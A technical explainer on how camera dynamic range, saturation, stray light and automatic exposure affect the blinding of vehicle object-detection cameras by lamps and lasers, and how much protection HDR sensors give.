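# Camera dynamic range as a defence against blinding light attacks on object detection

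## How a vehicle camera turns light into detected objects

Dynamic range is the ratio between the largest and smallest signals that an image sensor can record in one image. It matters for road safety because driver-assistance systems and self-driving vehicles use cameras to find signs, cars and people, and a strong lamp or laser pointed at a camera can erase part of the picture. Engineers call this reversible loss of image information under intense light blinding, or dazzle. A sensor with high dynamic range (HDR) records bright and dark parts of a scene in the same image, so it may keep objects visible that an ordinary sensor would lose.

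A bright light beside a stop sign may prevent a driver-assistance camera's software from detecting the sign, though a driver might still read it. The cause can lie in any of several steps between the road and the software. In *SoK*, a survey of 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) sort these steps into four layers: the physical world, the sensor layer, the data preparation layer and the application layer. The division is conceptual, and one chip may contain parts of two layers. Image data moves forward through all four, while control signals also travel back from the software to the sensor.

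### Lens, colour filter and pixel

A camera detects only things that emit or reflect light in its field of view. The sign reflects daylight or headlights and the lamp makes its own light, but a pixel's value depends only on how many photons arrive. The lens focuses the light from each direction onto its own spot on the sensor, so an object's position in the image shows its direction but not its distance. A little of the lamp's light also scatters in the windscreen, lens and housing and lands on pixels that should receive light only from the sign. This stray light matters a good deal when the lamp is strong.

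A camera's light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny colour filters covers the pixels. The most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of four pixels: one red, one blue and two green. The red face of the stop sign registers mainly in one pixel out of four, because the other filters absorb most of its light. Automotive sensors often use variants with "clear" pixels, which admit all colours. A clear pixel collects more light on a dark road, but a lamp also saturates it sooner. Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence in the literature that dealt with the filter mosaic.

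Each pixel then turns photons into electric charge. The European Machine Vision Association maintains a standard for describing sensors, and the current version for sensors with a linear response, EMVA (2021), models a pixel as a counter with a few known defects. The number of photons N that strike it is

N = A · E · t · λ / (h · c)

where A is the pixel's area, E the light power per unit area on the sensor, t the exposure time, λ the wavelength, h Planck's constant and c the speed of light. Only a fraction of the photons, the quantum efficiency, produce electrons. *Learning to See Through Dazzle* (2024), a paper on restoring images after laser dazzle, gives values for one sensor that make the rest easy to follow: a quantum efficiency of 0.56, room for 25,500 electrons per pixel, and a read noise of 10.5 electrons.

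Exposure time is how long the pixel collects light. Suppose the pixel is 3 micrometres on a side and receives one microwatt per square centimetre of green light from the white lettering of the stop sign for 10 milliseconds. The formula gives about 2,490 photons, which produce about 1,400 electrons. Doubling the exposure time would double both numbers.

That proportion holds until the pixel reaches its full-well capacity, the largest number of electrons it can hold, which here is 25,500. The pixel is then saturated and registers no more light. A patch of the scene about eighteen times as bright as the lettering reaches that limit within the same 10 milliseconds. The lamp easily saturates the pixels under its image, so they give the same value whether it is twenty or twenty thousand times as bright as the sign.

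Noise sets the limit at the dark end, and it has two main parts. The first is photon noise, or shot noise. Photons arrive at random, so repeated measurements of the same surface vary even in a perfect camera. The typical size of this variation is the square root of the number of electrons. For the lettering's 1,400 electrons it is about 37, under 3 percent of the signal, but for a dim surface that yields only 100 it is 10, a tenth of the signal. The second part, read noise, comes from the circuits that measure the charge and stays the same however much light arrives. The total noise is the square root of the sum of the two parts' squares. On the dim surface, 10 electrons of photon noise and 10.5 of read noise make 14.5 together, while on the lettering the read noise hardly changes the total. *Anti-Aliasing Snapshot HDR Imaging Using Non-Regular Sensing* (2026) describes both the maximum value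 and the noise as limits on dynamic range in its model of image acquisition.

### From charge to a raw image

The readout circuit converts each pixel's charge to a voltage, amplifies it and turns it into a whole number. Bit depth is how many binary digits that number can have. Ten bits allow 1,024 levels, so if the levels cover the example pixel's full 25,500 electrons, each step represents about 25 electrons. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so each step represents about 100. The dim surface above would then be recorded as level 1, and rounding would probably erase a slightly darker mark on it.

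A pixel's digital value also has a maximum. EMVA warns against confusing full-well capacity, the most charge a pixel can hold, with saturation capacity, the signal at which the camera's output starts to clip. Saturation capacity is normally lower because the output reaches its largest digital value before the pixel is full. Higher gain gives the dim parts of a scene more usable values, but it also makes the bright parts clip at lower light levels. A camera may therefore not use all of the full-well capacity listed on its data sheet.

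Most vehicle cameras use CMOS sensors, which often read the pixel array row by row, a scheme known as rolling shutter. Each row is exposed at a slightly different time, so a light that changes quickly during the frame leaves stripes across the image instead of brightening it evenly.

Many sensors do some processing on the chip, such as replacing the values of defective pixels, cropping the image or reducing noise. Automotive sensors often extend their dynamic range there too, either with several light-sensitive elements per pixel or by merging images taken with different settings. The sensor then outputs a raw image with one colour per pixel. If a pixel is clipped, the raw image contains no information about how far the light exceeded the maximum the sensor could record.

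### From the raw image to a list of objects

The image signal processor (ISP) belongs to the data preparation layer and turns the raw values into an ordinary colour picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the conventional order of steps: correction of defective pixels, demosaicing, noise reduction, colour correction, tone mapping and compression. Demosaicing and tone mapping matter most for a sign beside a lamp. Demosaicing estimates the two colours that each pixel did not measure from the pixels around it, so a saturated neighbour can distort the colour of a pixel that recorded its own light correctly. Tone mapping fits a wide range of recorded values into the narrower range of the output image. If it gives most of the output range to the lamp's surroundings, the sign and its background may be only a few levels apart in the picture, even though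 the sensor recorded them well.

The amount of information lost in the ISP varies. The test camera that Kühr and colleagues built from a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, provides the same capture as an uncompressed raw file with up to ten bits per pixel and, after the ISP, as a compressed file with eight bits per colour. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, argues more broadly that traditional ISPs suit human viewers, and that errors and losses accumulate at each step and harm the performance of downstream software. ISPs also make defences harder to assess. A pixel's behaviour can be worked out from a few published numbers, but many ISPs are proprietary, and outsiders can only find out what they do to a given scene by testing them.

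Automatic exposure is a control loop that uses the brightness of each finished picture to set the exposure time, and usually the gain, of the next. If the lamp makes the image too bright, the controller shortens the exposure, which also degrades pixels that the lamp's light never reached. If it cuts the exposure from 10 milliseconds to 1, for example, the signal in the sign's lettering falls from about 1,400 electrons to 140, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 36 to about 9.

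In the application layer, a trained network called an object detector receives the picture. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles, describes the detector's output as a set of triples, each with a box in the image, a class label and a confidence score. The score is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the network's computation favours the label. Software normally keeps only boxes that score above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it passes a stop sign that scores 0.9 to the rest of the vehicle, but drops the same sign if glare washes out its edges and lowers the score to 0.4. Most detectors work on the ISP's output, though some researchers feed them raw images to avoid the ISP losses described above.

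The detector passes on none of the picture's other information, including how good the picture was. A plain list of boxes is the same whether the roadside was empty or had a sign whose pixels were saturated. A detection with a high score can also be wrong under strong light. When Kühr and colleagues aimed a laser at their camera, the detector labelled a building as a train with a score of 0.99.

Failing to detect a sign does not necessarily lead to an accident. Khan and colleagues describe a chain from perception through planning to control in which each module relies on the output of the one before, so an error can cascade. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks and stress that an error must survive sensor fusion, tracking and planning before it changes what the vehicle does. They grade errors by criteria that include precision (how well the attacker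 controls the error) and continuity (whether it lasts from frame to frame). A steady lamp would seem to rate low on precision and high on continuity. The attacker has little control over which objects disappear, but they can stay undetected for as long as the light holds, which leaves a tracker that bridges short gaps with fewer detections to work from. Measurements of missed detections are therefore evidence about the camera and the detector, and only indirectly about collisions.

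### The attacker with a lamp

Research in this field usually assumes an attacker outside the vehicle with a light source and a line of sight to the camera. According to *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026), this attacker has no physical access to the camera and no access to its raw exposures, the ISP's firmware and settings, or the detector. The attacker can aim only approximately, and the effect depends on distance, angle and ambient light. But some facts about the target are public or visible from outside, such as the camera's approximate position and whether it uses HDR. The attacker can therefore be adaptive, which means knowing the defence and choosing the attack accordingly.

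Kühr and colleagues rated the risk of published attacks by combining impact with feasibility, along the lines of the automotive security standard ISO 21434. Of the three basic blinding studies in their survey, they rated one low risk, one medium and one high. The high-risk attack is hard to dismiss because it needed only standard equipment and little expertise, at distances of up to ten metres. These ratings are judgements about individual papers, not accident statistics, and their spread suggests that the risk depends on the set-up.

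Blinding removes information from the image, either by saturating pixels or by adding stray light that hides a faint difference between a sign and its background. Kühr and colleagues class the result as a denial of service. Other attacks add false information, for example by projecting a picture onto a surface, producing coloured stripes through the rolling shutter, or creating reflections inside the lens that resemble an object. In those cases the sensor can work as designed and accurately record misleading light.

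An attack can destroy detail in the image or add false information to it, and either can make the detector miss an object or report an invented or mislabelled one. Rolling-shutter stripes add false information, but they can make a detector miss an object even when no pixel has saturated. When the detector labelled a building as a train, the laser had mainly destroyed detail, but the detector reported an object that was not there. The state of the image is a better guide for judging a sensor than the detector's output, because more dynamic range can preserve a difference in brightness that would otherwise have clipped but cannot distinguish a projected sign from a painted one.

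IEEE's (2025) automotive image-quality standard covers flare, flicker and noise as well as dynamic range, and a bright light near a stop sign can involve all four at once. Some HDR cameras have an added weakness because they merge exposures taken one after another and rely on the light staying constant between them. Domeke and colleagues used a pulsed lamp to violate that condition.

The value of dynamic range as a defence depends on the answers to three questions. How far does it limit blinding, and how much of that limit can a defender calculate from the sensor's properties? Which light attacks does it help against, and which does it leave unaffected or make possible? Could a detector with the right training do as well with an ordinary sensor?

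## What intense light does to a camera

A strong light can degrade a camera's picture in five ways, and several usually occur together. The light saturates the pixels under the source's image. Charge or electrical signal may spread from those pixels to their neighbours. Stray light reaches the rest of the frame. Automatic exposure responds to the brightness by darkening the whole picture. A powerful enough laser can also damage the sensor permanently. More dynamic range helps against some of these effects more than others, so an engineer has to work out which ones caused the loss in a blinded picture.

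| Effect | Appearance in the image | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation at the source's image | A featureless white patch centred on the source | Raw values in the patch sit at the maximum; a shorter exposure shrinks it |
| Spreading charge or signal | Streaks or halos next to the patch, often along rows or columns | The streaks stay parallel to the pixel grid when the camera rotates |
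| Stray light | A veil over dark areas, sometimes with ghost spots | Dark areas have raised values below the maximum; shading the lens from the source removes the veil |
| Automatic exposure | The whole scene turns dark, often after a short delay | The exposure time or gain recorded with the frame has dropped |
| Permanent damage | Spots or lines that do not follow the scene | The marks remain at the same pixels after the light has gone |

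These checks work best on raw images. After tone mapping, a clipped pixel may no longer have the largest value in the picture, and the ISP may have brightened a darkened frame. Saturation and stray light also overlap near the source, where stray light is often strong enough to saturate pixels by itself. This makes the white patch much larger than the true image of the lamp or laser.

### The light level that fills a pixel

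Saturation irradiance is the light power per unit area at the sensor that just fills a pixel during one exposure. It follows from the photon formula for a single pixel: set the number of electrons equal to the full-well capacity and solve for the light. Ritt and Eberle (2012), in *Automatic Suppression of Intense Monochromatic Light in Electro-Optical Sensors*, write the result as

E_sat = C · h · c / (λ · η · A · t)

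where C is the full-well capacity in electrons, h Planck's constant, c the speed of light, λ the wavelength, η the quantum efficiency, A the pixel's area and t the exposure time.

Each pixel in the example sensor holds 25,500 electrons and has a quantum efficiency of 0.56, so about 45,500 photons will fill it. At a wavelength of 550 nanometres (green light), those photons carry a total of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. If the pixel is a square 2.9 micrometres on a side, its area is 8.4 square micrometres, and light of about 0.02 watts per square metre will fill it during an exposure of 0.1 seconds. Shortening the exposure to 1 millisecond raises the intensity needed a hundredfold, to 2 watts per square metre, but also cuts the signal from a stop sign by the same factor.

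Ritt and Eberle calculated that their camera saturates at 0.08 watts per square metre with a 20-millisecond exposure. They estimated its full-well capacity with a rule of thumb of 1,500 electrons per square micrometre of pixel. Under that rule, pixel area doesn't affect the saturation level, because a larger pixel holds more electrons but also collects more light. Small pixels therefore saturate at a lower light level only if they hold fewer electrons per unit of area.

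A pixel saturates at a somewhat lower irradiance than the formula gives, because the camera's output usually clips before the pixel is full and light from the ordinary scene has already used part of the pixel's capacity. In *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, Ritt (2019) halves the saturation irradiance to account for the scene light, because automatic exposure normally sets the average pixel to about half its maximum.

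All these values apply at the sensor, behind the lens. Far less light is enough in front of the lens, because the lens gathers a laser beam over its whole aperture and concentrates it on a few pixels. Westgate, in *How to Determine the LIDT of 2-D Imaging Arrays*, puts this optical gain at a million or more in many systems. With a gain of a million, the example pixel saturates at 0.02 microwatts per square metre at the lens. The gain is lower for a nearby lamp, because its image is larger and spreads the light over more pixels. Even so, a strong source will saturate the pixels directly under it in any realistic sensor. Ritt and Eberle calculated that a small green laser would exceed their camera's saturation level by a factor of more than 100,000 at any distance under a kilometre. Road safety depends more on how much of the surrounding picture is lost as well.

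### Why the saturated patch grows slowly

Even a perfect lens cannot focus a distant point of light to a point. Light spreads slightly as it passes through the aperture, an effect called diffraction, and forms a bright central spot with faint rings around it. Averaged over the rings, the irradiance falls with the cube of the distance from the centre. For a beam much wider than the lens, Ritt's approximation is

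E(r) = P · T · λ · F / (π³ · r³)

where r is the distance from the centre of the spot on the sensor, P the light power entering the lens, T the fraction that the lens transmits and F the f-number (focal length divided by aperture diameter). Pixels saturate out to the radius at which E(r) equals the saturation irradiance:

r_sat = [P · T · λ · F / (π³ · E_sat)]^(1/3)

The diameter of the patch therefore grows with the cube root of the light, so a thousandfold increase makes the patch ten times as wide and a hundred times as large in area. In Ritt and Eberle's example, with an f-number of 10, diffraction from a spot 100,000 times brighter than saturation would saturate a circle only about 0.17 millimetres across, or some 70 pixels. The diameter also shrinks with the cube root of the saturation irradiance, so a sensor that tolerates ten times as much light has a patch a little under half as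 wide.

Benoist and Schleijpen (2014), in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, tested a model of this kind by aiming a continuous green laser at CCD cameras, which use an older type of sensor than most vehicle cameras. At relatively low irradiance, the model accurately predicted the saturated area, including the cube-root growth of its diameter.

CMOS sensors come close to the same relation. In *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) aimed a green laser at two of them with the same pixel size and resolution and counted saturated pixels as the light increased. If the diameter follows a cube-root law, the area should grow as the light to the power 0.67. They measured exponents of 0.66 for a back-illuminated sensor, whose light-sensitive layer lies in front of the wiring, and 0.73 for a front-illuminated one, where light has to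 pass the wiring first. They attribute the difference to the metal wires scattering light, but did not test this separately. At about a billionth of a watt per square centimetre at the lens, only 10 to 30 pixels saturated. They estimated that saturating almost all of the sensor's 4.2 million pixels would take more than ten million times as much light, and about 25 percent more for the back-illuminated sensor than for the front-illuminated one.

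According to Wang and colleagues, mid-infrared tests by Schleijpen and co-workers in 2007 found that the radius of the patch grew as the cube root of the irradiance at low levels but almost as the square root at higher levels, for reasons that remained unexplained. *Laser dazzling of focal plane array cameras* (2007) reports a strongly non-linear detector response to short, intense pulses. The cube root is therefore a good guide for steady light and small patches, but it underestimates the size of large ones.

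Some of the spreading is electrical. In a CCD, charge that overflows a full pixel can spill into the next one and leave a bright streak along a column, an effect called blooming. CMOS pixels have their own readout transistors and are less prone to long streaks, but signal can still leak between neighbours as crosstalk. The front-illuminated sensor in Wang and colleagues' test also showed what they call over-saturation. They tentatively attribute it to a circuit that reads each pixel twice and subtracts the first value from the second. If intense light has already raised the first reading, the difference shrinks, and the brightest point in the scene can appear dark. Wang and colleagues counted over-saturated pixels as saturated, because a program that looks only for pixels at the maximum value would miss them.

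### Stray light across the frame

Every glass surface in a lens is slightly rough and scatters a little light. In the model that Ritt adopts, the scattered light is roughly constant within a small angle of the source and then falls as a power of the angle. For lenses whose properties nobody has measured, he proposes an exponent of −2.5 and an inner angle of about a third of a degree. Beyond that angle, doubling the distance from the source in degrees divides the scattered light by 5.7 and the diffracted light by eight, so scattered light is weaker than diffracted light near the source but exceeds it further out.

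Where scattering dominates, the exponent also determines how the patch grows. Its diameter increases as the light to the power 0.4 if the exponent is −2.5, and as the square root of the light if the exponent is −2. An exponent of −2 would fit the unexplained mid-infrared result, but that agreement alone does not prove that scattering was the cause.

Ritt compared his model with pictures from two CMOS cameras exposed to 24 levels of laser light. The model could predict the size of the smallest patches from diffraction alone, but it needed the scattering term for the largest. Except for very small patches, the irradiance calculated for a given patch size was within a factor of two of the measured value, even though the scattering values came from other lenses. Ritt (2023) later found, in *Laser Safety*, that stray light dominates whenever the patch spans more than a tenth of the field of view,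 and patches of that size are the ones that matter for a driver-assistance camera.

Such weak light is hard to measure beside such a bright spot. Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle (2020), in *Estimation of Lens Stray Light*, calculated an irradiance of about 10,000 watts per square metre at the centre of a focused laser spot and about 0.0001 far from it, a difference of eight orders of magnitude. A typical camera covers only about 60 decibels, a factor of 1,000, so they had to combine eight acquisitions with different exposure times and laser powers to record one complete profile.

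Stray light can hide a sign without saturating any of its pixels. Suppose the white lettering of a stop sign produces 1,400 electrons per pixel and the red face 400, and stray light adds 10,000 to each. The difference is still 1,000 electrons, and the pixels are less than half full. But photon noise grows with the total light, so the noise in the lettering rises from about 39 electrons to 107. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which is the brightness difference divided by the noise, falls from about 26 to 9. A larger full-well capacity would not restore the ratio, because the added noise comes from the stray light itself.

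Lenses differ most in how strongly they scatter light. Among the lenses Ritt first measured, scattering fell with angle at similar rates, but its overall strength varied so much that he doubted a single value could suit them all. Schwarz, Ritt and Eberle note in *Estimation of Lens Stray Light* (2022) that the model also leaves out repeated reflections between surfaces and scattering from the lens housing. In a vehicle, the windscreen and any dirt or scratches on it also scatter light.

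In October 2018 a NATO research group, SET-249, mounted sensors in a cable car in Germany and aimed lasers at them from the base station. In *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios*, Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues compared a camera behind a used aircraft canopy with one outside it and found that the canopy substantially changed the dazzle pattern. In separate tests on CMOS cameras, the dazzled area grew with irradiance, and dazzling was effective at a few microwatts per square centimetre. If that figure refers to light at the lens, as is usual in this work, it is roughly a million times the level at which the example pixel first saturates with a 0.1-second exposure. Almost any direct beam will produce a white dot, but it takes far more light to obscure a useful part of the view. The trial supports testing vehicle cameras behind their own glass,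 but its measurements can't replace those tests because a canopy differs from a windscreen.

### How automatic exposure reacts

Automatic exposure helps when the whole scene becomes brighter, but it works poorly against a small, intense source. Cutting exposure tenfold removes nine-tenths of the signal from every other object, yet where diffraction dominates, the white patch around the source only shrinks to a little under half its width. The exposure controller also takes several frames to settle, and making it faster would make the image brightness unstable.

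Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested these reactions on a commercial driver-assistance camera, the MobilEye C2-270, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). They treated the camera as a black box and used only cheap light sources (white, near-ultraviolet and infrared LEDs and a small laser). The camera faced a checkerboard in a laboratory, with each LED source no more than two metres away, and they ran the LED tests both in a lit room and in darkness. To measure blinding, they compared the picture's histogram, the count of pixels at each grey level, with the light off and on. A correlation of 1 means the two histograms match, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

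The laser reduced the correlation to 0.15 and hid part of the checkerboard. A white LED at full power gave correlations of 0.11 to 0.32 in darkness and 0.40 to 0.94 in the lit room. The saturation formula explains why the values were higher in the lit room, since a camera in bright surroundings already uses a short exposure and so tolerates more light. The infrared sources did not obscure the whole picture in this test, though Petit and colleagues state that the camera no longer recognised a vehicle with several infrared LEDs mounted on it.

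In a separate experiment, Petit and colleagues measured how quickly the camera recovered after a light was suddenly switched on. They put a black curtain behind the light to make the camera as sensitive as possible. With the white LED, the picture began to recover after about 0.4 to 1.7 seconds, as the controls adapted. In one recording, an infrared array blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds, including 0.3 seconds after the light went off. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 8 metres in 0.3 seconds. The picture did not recover under the laser, which was too strong for the controls to compensate for. This alone does not show that the sensor was damaged.

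The experiments showed that inexpensive equipment could overwhelm a camera then on sale, and that changing light could exploit the controller's delay. They are weaker evidence about missed signs and pedestrians. A histogram doesn't record where pixels are, so a white patch over empty sky can produce the same correlation as one over a child. The correlation also combines saturation, stray light and exposure changes in one number. The camera is now more than a decade old, and the short laboratory distances avoided the problem of aiming at a moving car.

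### Permanent damage

Dazzle ends when the light does, or shortly afterwards. But a focused laser can also destroy pixels, and at higher power whole rows or columns can fail. Ritt cites Schwarz and colleagues, who measured the damage threshold of one CMOS sensor as 73 kilowatts per square centimetre at the sensor, for one second of continuous green laser light. Ritt expects the thresholds of other silicon sensors to be between 10 and 100 kilowatts per square centimetre.

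The damage threshold of 73 kilowatts per square centimetre is 730 million watts per square metre. The example pixel saturates at 2 watts per square metre with a 1-millisecond exposure, so damage begins between eight and nine orders of magnitude higher. A shorter exposure narrows this gap because it raises the saturation level but does not change the damage threshold. The gap is between six and seven orders of magnitude at 10 microseconds, and more than ten at 0.1 seconds. Ritt calculated that one of his test cameras would need an exposure below a tenth of a picosecond for damage to come before saturation.

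This wide margin applies only to the first saturated pixel. Because the saturated patch grows slowly, saturating the whole frame takes millions of times more light and uses up most of the margin. Wang and colleagues' front-illuminated camera would need about 12 milliwatts per square centimetre at the lens for almost complete saturation. For the damaged sensor behind an 80-millimetre lens, Ritt calculated a worst-case safe limit of 5.5 milliwatts per square centimetre. The figures are for different lenses and beams, and Ritt notes that in practice a camera can usually be completely dazzled without harm. They still suggest that a laser able to white out an entire frame should be treated as a possible cause of damage and the sensor checked afterwards.

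Ritt turns such limits into hazard distances, as laser safety rules do for the human eye. The sensor's hazard distance is the range at which the beam has weakened to the highest exposure that will not damage the sensor. It was 276 metres in his worked example, which used a laboratory laser with a narrow beam. A corresponding dazzle distance uses the exposure that saturates a chosen fraction of the view, such as a tenth or a half. Both distances have to be recalculated for a different camera, since the damage limit alone varies with the fourth power of the f-number and the inverse square of the focal length.

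In his later paper, Ritt found that a camera very close to some lasers can be safer than one further away. Near the source, the beam may be narrower than the lens aperture, and a narrower beam diffracts into a wider spot on the sensor, which lowers the peak irradiance. Even in an example he chose to make the effect visible, the safe region extended only a few metres from the laser. For outdoor use, he recommends calculating only the outer limit of the danger zone.

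## How dynamic range is measured and how much protection it gives

Makers of HDR image sensors often quote a dynamic range of 120 decibels or more, while an ordinary sensor covers about 60 to 70. An engineer can calculate much of the protection the extra range gives against a blinding light, but only if the figures use the same definition of dynamic range. Often they don't, and two ways of rating the same camera can differ by 40 decibels, a factor of 100.

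### What the decibel figure means

The dynamic range of a sensor is

DR = 20 · log₁₀(S_max / S_min)

where S_max is the largest signal a pixel can record before it saturates and S_min is the smallest signal that counts as detectable. Koren, in *Measuring the impact of flare light on Dynamic Range*, gives the usual convention for S_min, which is the point where the signal equals the noise. The example pixel from the earlier sections holds 25,500 electrons and has a read noise of 10.5, so the ratio is about 2,430 and the dynamic range about 68 decibels. Strictly, even a tiny signal adds a little photon noise, so signal and noise are equal at 11 electrons instead of 10.5. This lowers the result by less than half a decibel.

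A signal no larger than the noise is of little use for recognition. If S_min is instead defined as the signal that is ten times the noise, it rises to about 166 electrons, and the same pixel's dynamic range falls to 44 decibels.

Bit depth limits dynamic range but does not determine it. Twelve bits give 4,096 levels, enough to span 72 decibels, and a sensor with a linear output needs about 20 bits to cover 120 decibels. But when Ritt and colleagues measured their 12-bit camera, its output saturated at level 3,861 and its smallest detectable signal was at about level 6, a range of 56 to 57 decibels. Gain also affects dynamic range. High gain makes the output clip before the pixel is full, as described earlier, but it lowers read noise, according to Teledyne Vision Solutions' *New Era in Dynamic Range and Linearity for Scientific CMOS Cameras*.

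Changing a camera's sensitivity, meaning how much signal it produces from a given amount of light, moves the recordable range up or down without widening it. If a camera cuts its exposure tenfold, it can record lights ten times as bright, but the darkest object it can detect must also be ten times as bright, so a 68-decibel range stays at 68 decibels. A sensor can widen its range by combining pixels of different sensitivity in one image. *A 3.0 µm Pixels and 1.5 µm Pixels Combined Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor* describes such a sensor, in which a pixel that holds 9,400 electrons with a noise of 1.4 electrons covers about 77 decibels. The grey-filtered pixels have a twentieth of the sensitivity of the clear ones, which adds 26 decibels and gives the 103 decibels that the paper reports.

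Scene contrast depends on what is in view, not on the camera. The lettering of the example stop sign is 3.5 times as bright as its red face, a contrast of 11 decibels that almost any camera can record. The light source beside the sign makes the scene hard to record. The laser spot that Ritt and colleagues calculated spans eight orders of magnitude, or 160 decibels, which is 40 decibels more than a 120-decibel sensor can record.

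Tone mapping changes how the recorded range appears in the output picture. If an ISP compresses 120 decibels into eight bits with a simple logarithmic curve, each step represents a brightness difference of about 5.6 percent, and the sign's lettering and face end up 23 levels apart. Real ISPs often do better by adapting the curve to each part of the picture. Koren photographed a chart with a Google Pixel phone and found that its HDR mode flattened overall contrast but roughly tripled the difference between neighbouring patches. The signal-to-noise ratio of that difference improved by 7 to 10 decibels. This mode also merges several underexposed images and reduces noise, so tone mapping was not the only cause.

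### Why a camera has less range than its sensor

Testers usually measure a sensor's dynamic range by the EMVA method. They light the sensor evenly, record an image, change the light level and repeat. Koren points out that each image has no dynamic range, so no bright area can scatter light onto a dark one. He therefore calls the result a best case.

To measure a whole camera's dynamic range, testers photograph a backlit chart of 20 to 36 grey patches through the lens. The result depends heavily on the definition used, as Koren's measurements of a conventional camera, the Canon EOS 6D, show. The sensor's range was 71.7 decibels. Measured through the lens, the camera's range was 66.3 decibels down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, but 41.8 decibels down to a ratio of 10. Another method counts every light level at which the output still changes noticeably with the light. It gave 82.9 decibels,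 although noise at the dark end of that range was about three times the signal. Koren advises against this method and suspects marketing departments of encouraging it. He warns that stray light could raise the figure, because it can make dark patches near a bright one appear to respond to the chart.

The loss is larger with HDR sensors. Koren reports that the best cameras he had seen had a dynamic range below 90 decibels, although their sensors were specified at 120 or more. He works for Imatest, which sells test charts. The cameras he tested are several years old, so newer lenses may do better, but the physical cause remains and matters more as sensors improve.

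### What 120 decibels is worth against a bright source

A range of 120 decibels is a ratio of one million, about 412 times the example pixel's 2,430. If all the additional range is at the bright end and the read noise is the same, the HDR sensor behaves like a pixel that can hold 10.5 million electrons and takes 412 times as much light to saturate.

Raising the saturation irradiance about 400 times shrinks the saturated patch by a much smaller factor. Where diffraction spreads the light, the patch's diameter is inversely proportional to the cube root of the saturation irradiance, so the patch becomes about 7.4 times narrower and covers about 55 times fewer pixels. A patch that hid 30 percent of the picture's width would then hide about 4 percent.

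The benefit can also be expressed as distance. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so the lamp has to be about 20 times closer to deliver 412 times as much light. A lamp that just begins to saturate the ordinary sensor from 400 metres away would have to be about 20 metres away to begin saturating the HDR sensor.

These results change considerably when one of the assumptions fails. The table changes one assumption at a time.

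| Case | Light needed to saturate | Saturated patch | Distance at which saturation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All additional range at the bright end | 412 times as much | 7.4 times narrower | 20 times closer |
| Read noise also falls, from 10.5 to 1.4 electrons | 55 times | 3.8 times narrower | 7.4 times closer |
| HDR camera exposes 11 times longer | 37 times | 3.3 times narrower | 6.1 times closer |
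| Scene light already half fills the ordinary pixel | 820 times | 9.4 times narrower | 29 times closer |
| Scattering spreads the light instead of diffraction | 412 times | 11 times narrower | 20 times closer |

A sensor designer can widen dynamic range by reducing noise instead of raising the saturation level. Lower noise helps on dark roads but does not protect against a blinding lamp. With the 1.4 electrons of noise in the sensor described above, more than 17 of the additional 52 decibels would extend the range at the dark end. Two sensors rated at 120 decibels can therefore differ widely in how much light they tolerate, so a buyer needs to know the saturation level as well as the range.

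Longer exposures use up some of the gain too. In an interview with AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensors, Gabriel Bowers of the driver-assistance company Mobileye explains that newer HDR pixels store more charge so that the camera can expose for longer, which stops flickering LED lamps from appearing dark in some frames. He gives the example of an 11-millisecond exposure. If an ordinary camera would have used 1 millisecond in the same scene, the 412-fold gain falls to about 37-fold against a steady light.

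The HDR sensor has the advantage in two of the cases. In the first, scene light has half filled an ordinary pixel, leaving room for only 12,750 more electrons, but takes up almost none of the HDR pixel's capacity. In the second, scattering dominates, and raising the saturation level narrows the patch more. Ritt's measurements to test his model allow a rough check. In one series, making the light 408 times weaker reduced the patch's radius from 222 pixels to 23, a factor of 9.7. Raising the saturation level 408 times should have nearly the same effect. The reduction lies between the values for diffraction and scattering, as expected for a patch that both helped to form.

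The distance calculation is less reliable because it assumes that the lamp looks like a point. Once a lamp is close enough for its image to cover several pixels, moving it closer enlarges the image without making it brighter, so a sensor that can record the lamp's surface at 20 metres can usually still do so at 5. Stray light still increases, because more of the lamp's light enters the lens. The inverse-square rule also fails near a laser, where the beam has barely begun to widen. Further out, the beam may still be far too strong for the sensor. The small laser in Ritt and Eberle's example produced more than 100,000 times their camera's saturation level, so a sensor that tolerated 412 times as much light would still receive over 240 times its limit at the centre of the spot.

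### Stray light reaches every sensor

In every case in the table, a pixel counts as safe if it does not saturate. Stray light can also spoil an unsaturated pixel, and the amount of stray light is the same whichever sensor is used.

Testers call the even part of this light veiling glare. The ISO 18844 test that Koren used measures it with a white chart containing black cavities, which should send almost no light to the camera. Any light that appears in their image must have come from somewhere else. The result is

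veiling glare = 100% · Y_B / Y_W

where Y_B is the brightness recorded in a cavity and Y_W that of the white area nearby. With a high-quality lens, Koren measured 0.187 percent, a ratio of about 55 decibels.

A 120-decibel sensor may still be useful despite that value, which Koren calls an extreme worst case and hardly a realistic use of a camera. White surrounds each cavity on all sides, which is rare on a road. Also, a dark object at that level is as bright as the stray light over it and may still be detectable. Suppose the white area almost fills the HDR pixel's 10.5 million electrons. The cavities then collect about 19,600 electrons of stray light, with a photon noise of about 140. Differences larger than 140 electrons can still stand out, which leaves a usable range of about 97 decibels. With the same lens, the ordinary sensor collects only 48 electrons in the cavities, and its range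 falls from 68 decibels to 66. The lens thus reduces the ordinary sensor's range by less than 2 decibels and the HDR sensor's by more than 22.

A lamp is smaller than a white chart but far brighter. If it is a million times as bright as a white surface and fills one ten-thousandth of the frame, it sends 100 times as much light into the lens as a white surface filling the whole frame. If stray light spread evenly and in the proportion that Koren measured, it would be 19 percent as bright as the white surface. Real stray light is stronger near the lamp and weaker far from it. The ISO measurement ignores this variation, so it can rank lenses misleadingly. A consumer zoom lens scored 0.130 percent in Koren's glare test, slightly better than the high-quality lens, yet faint patches were harder to see in its pictures.

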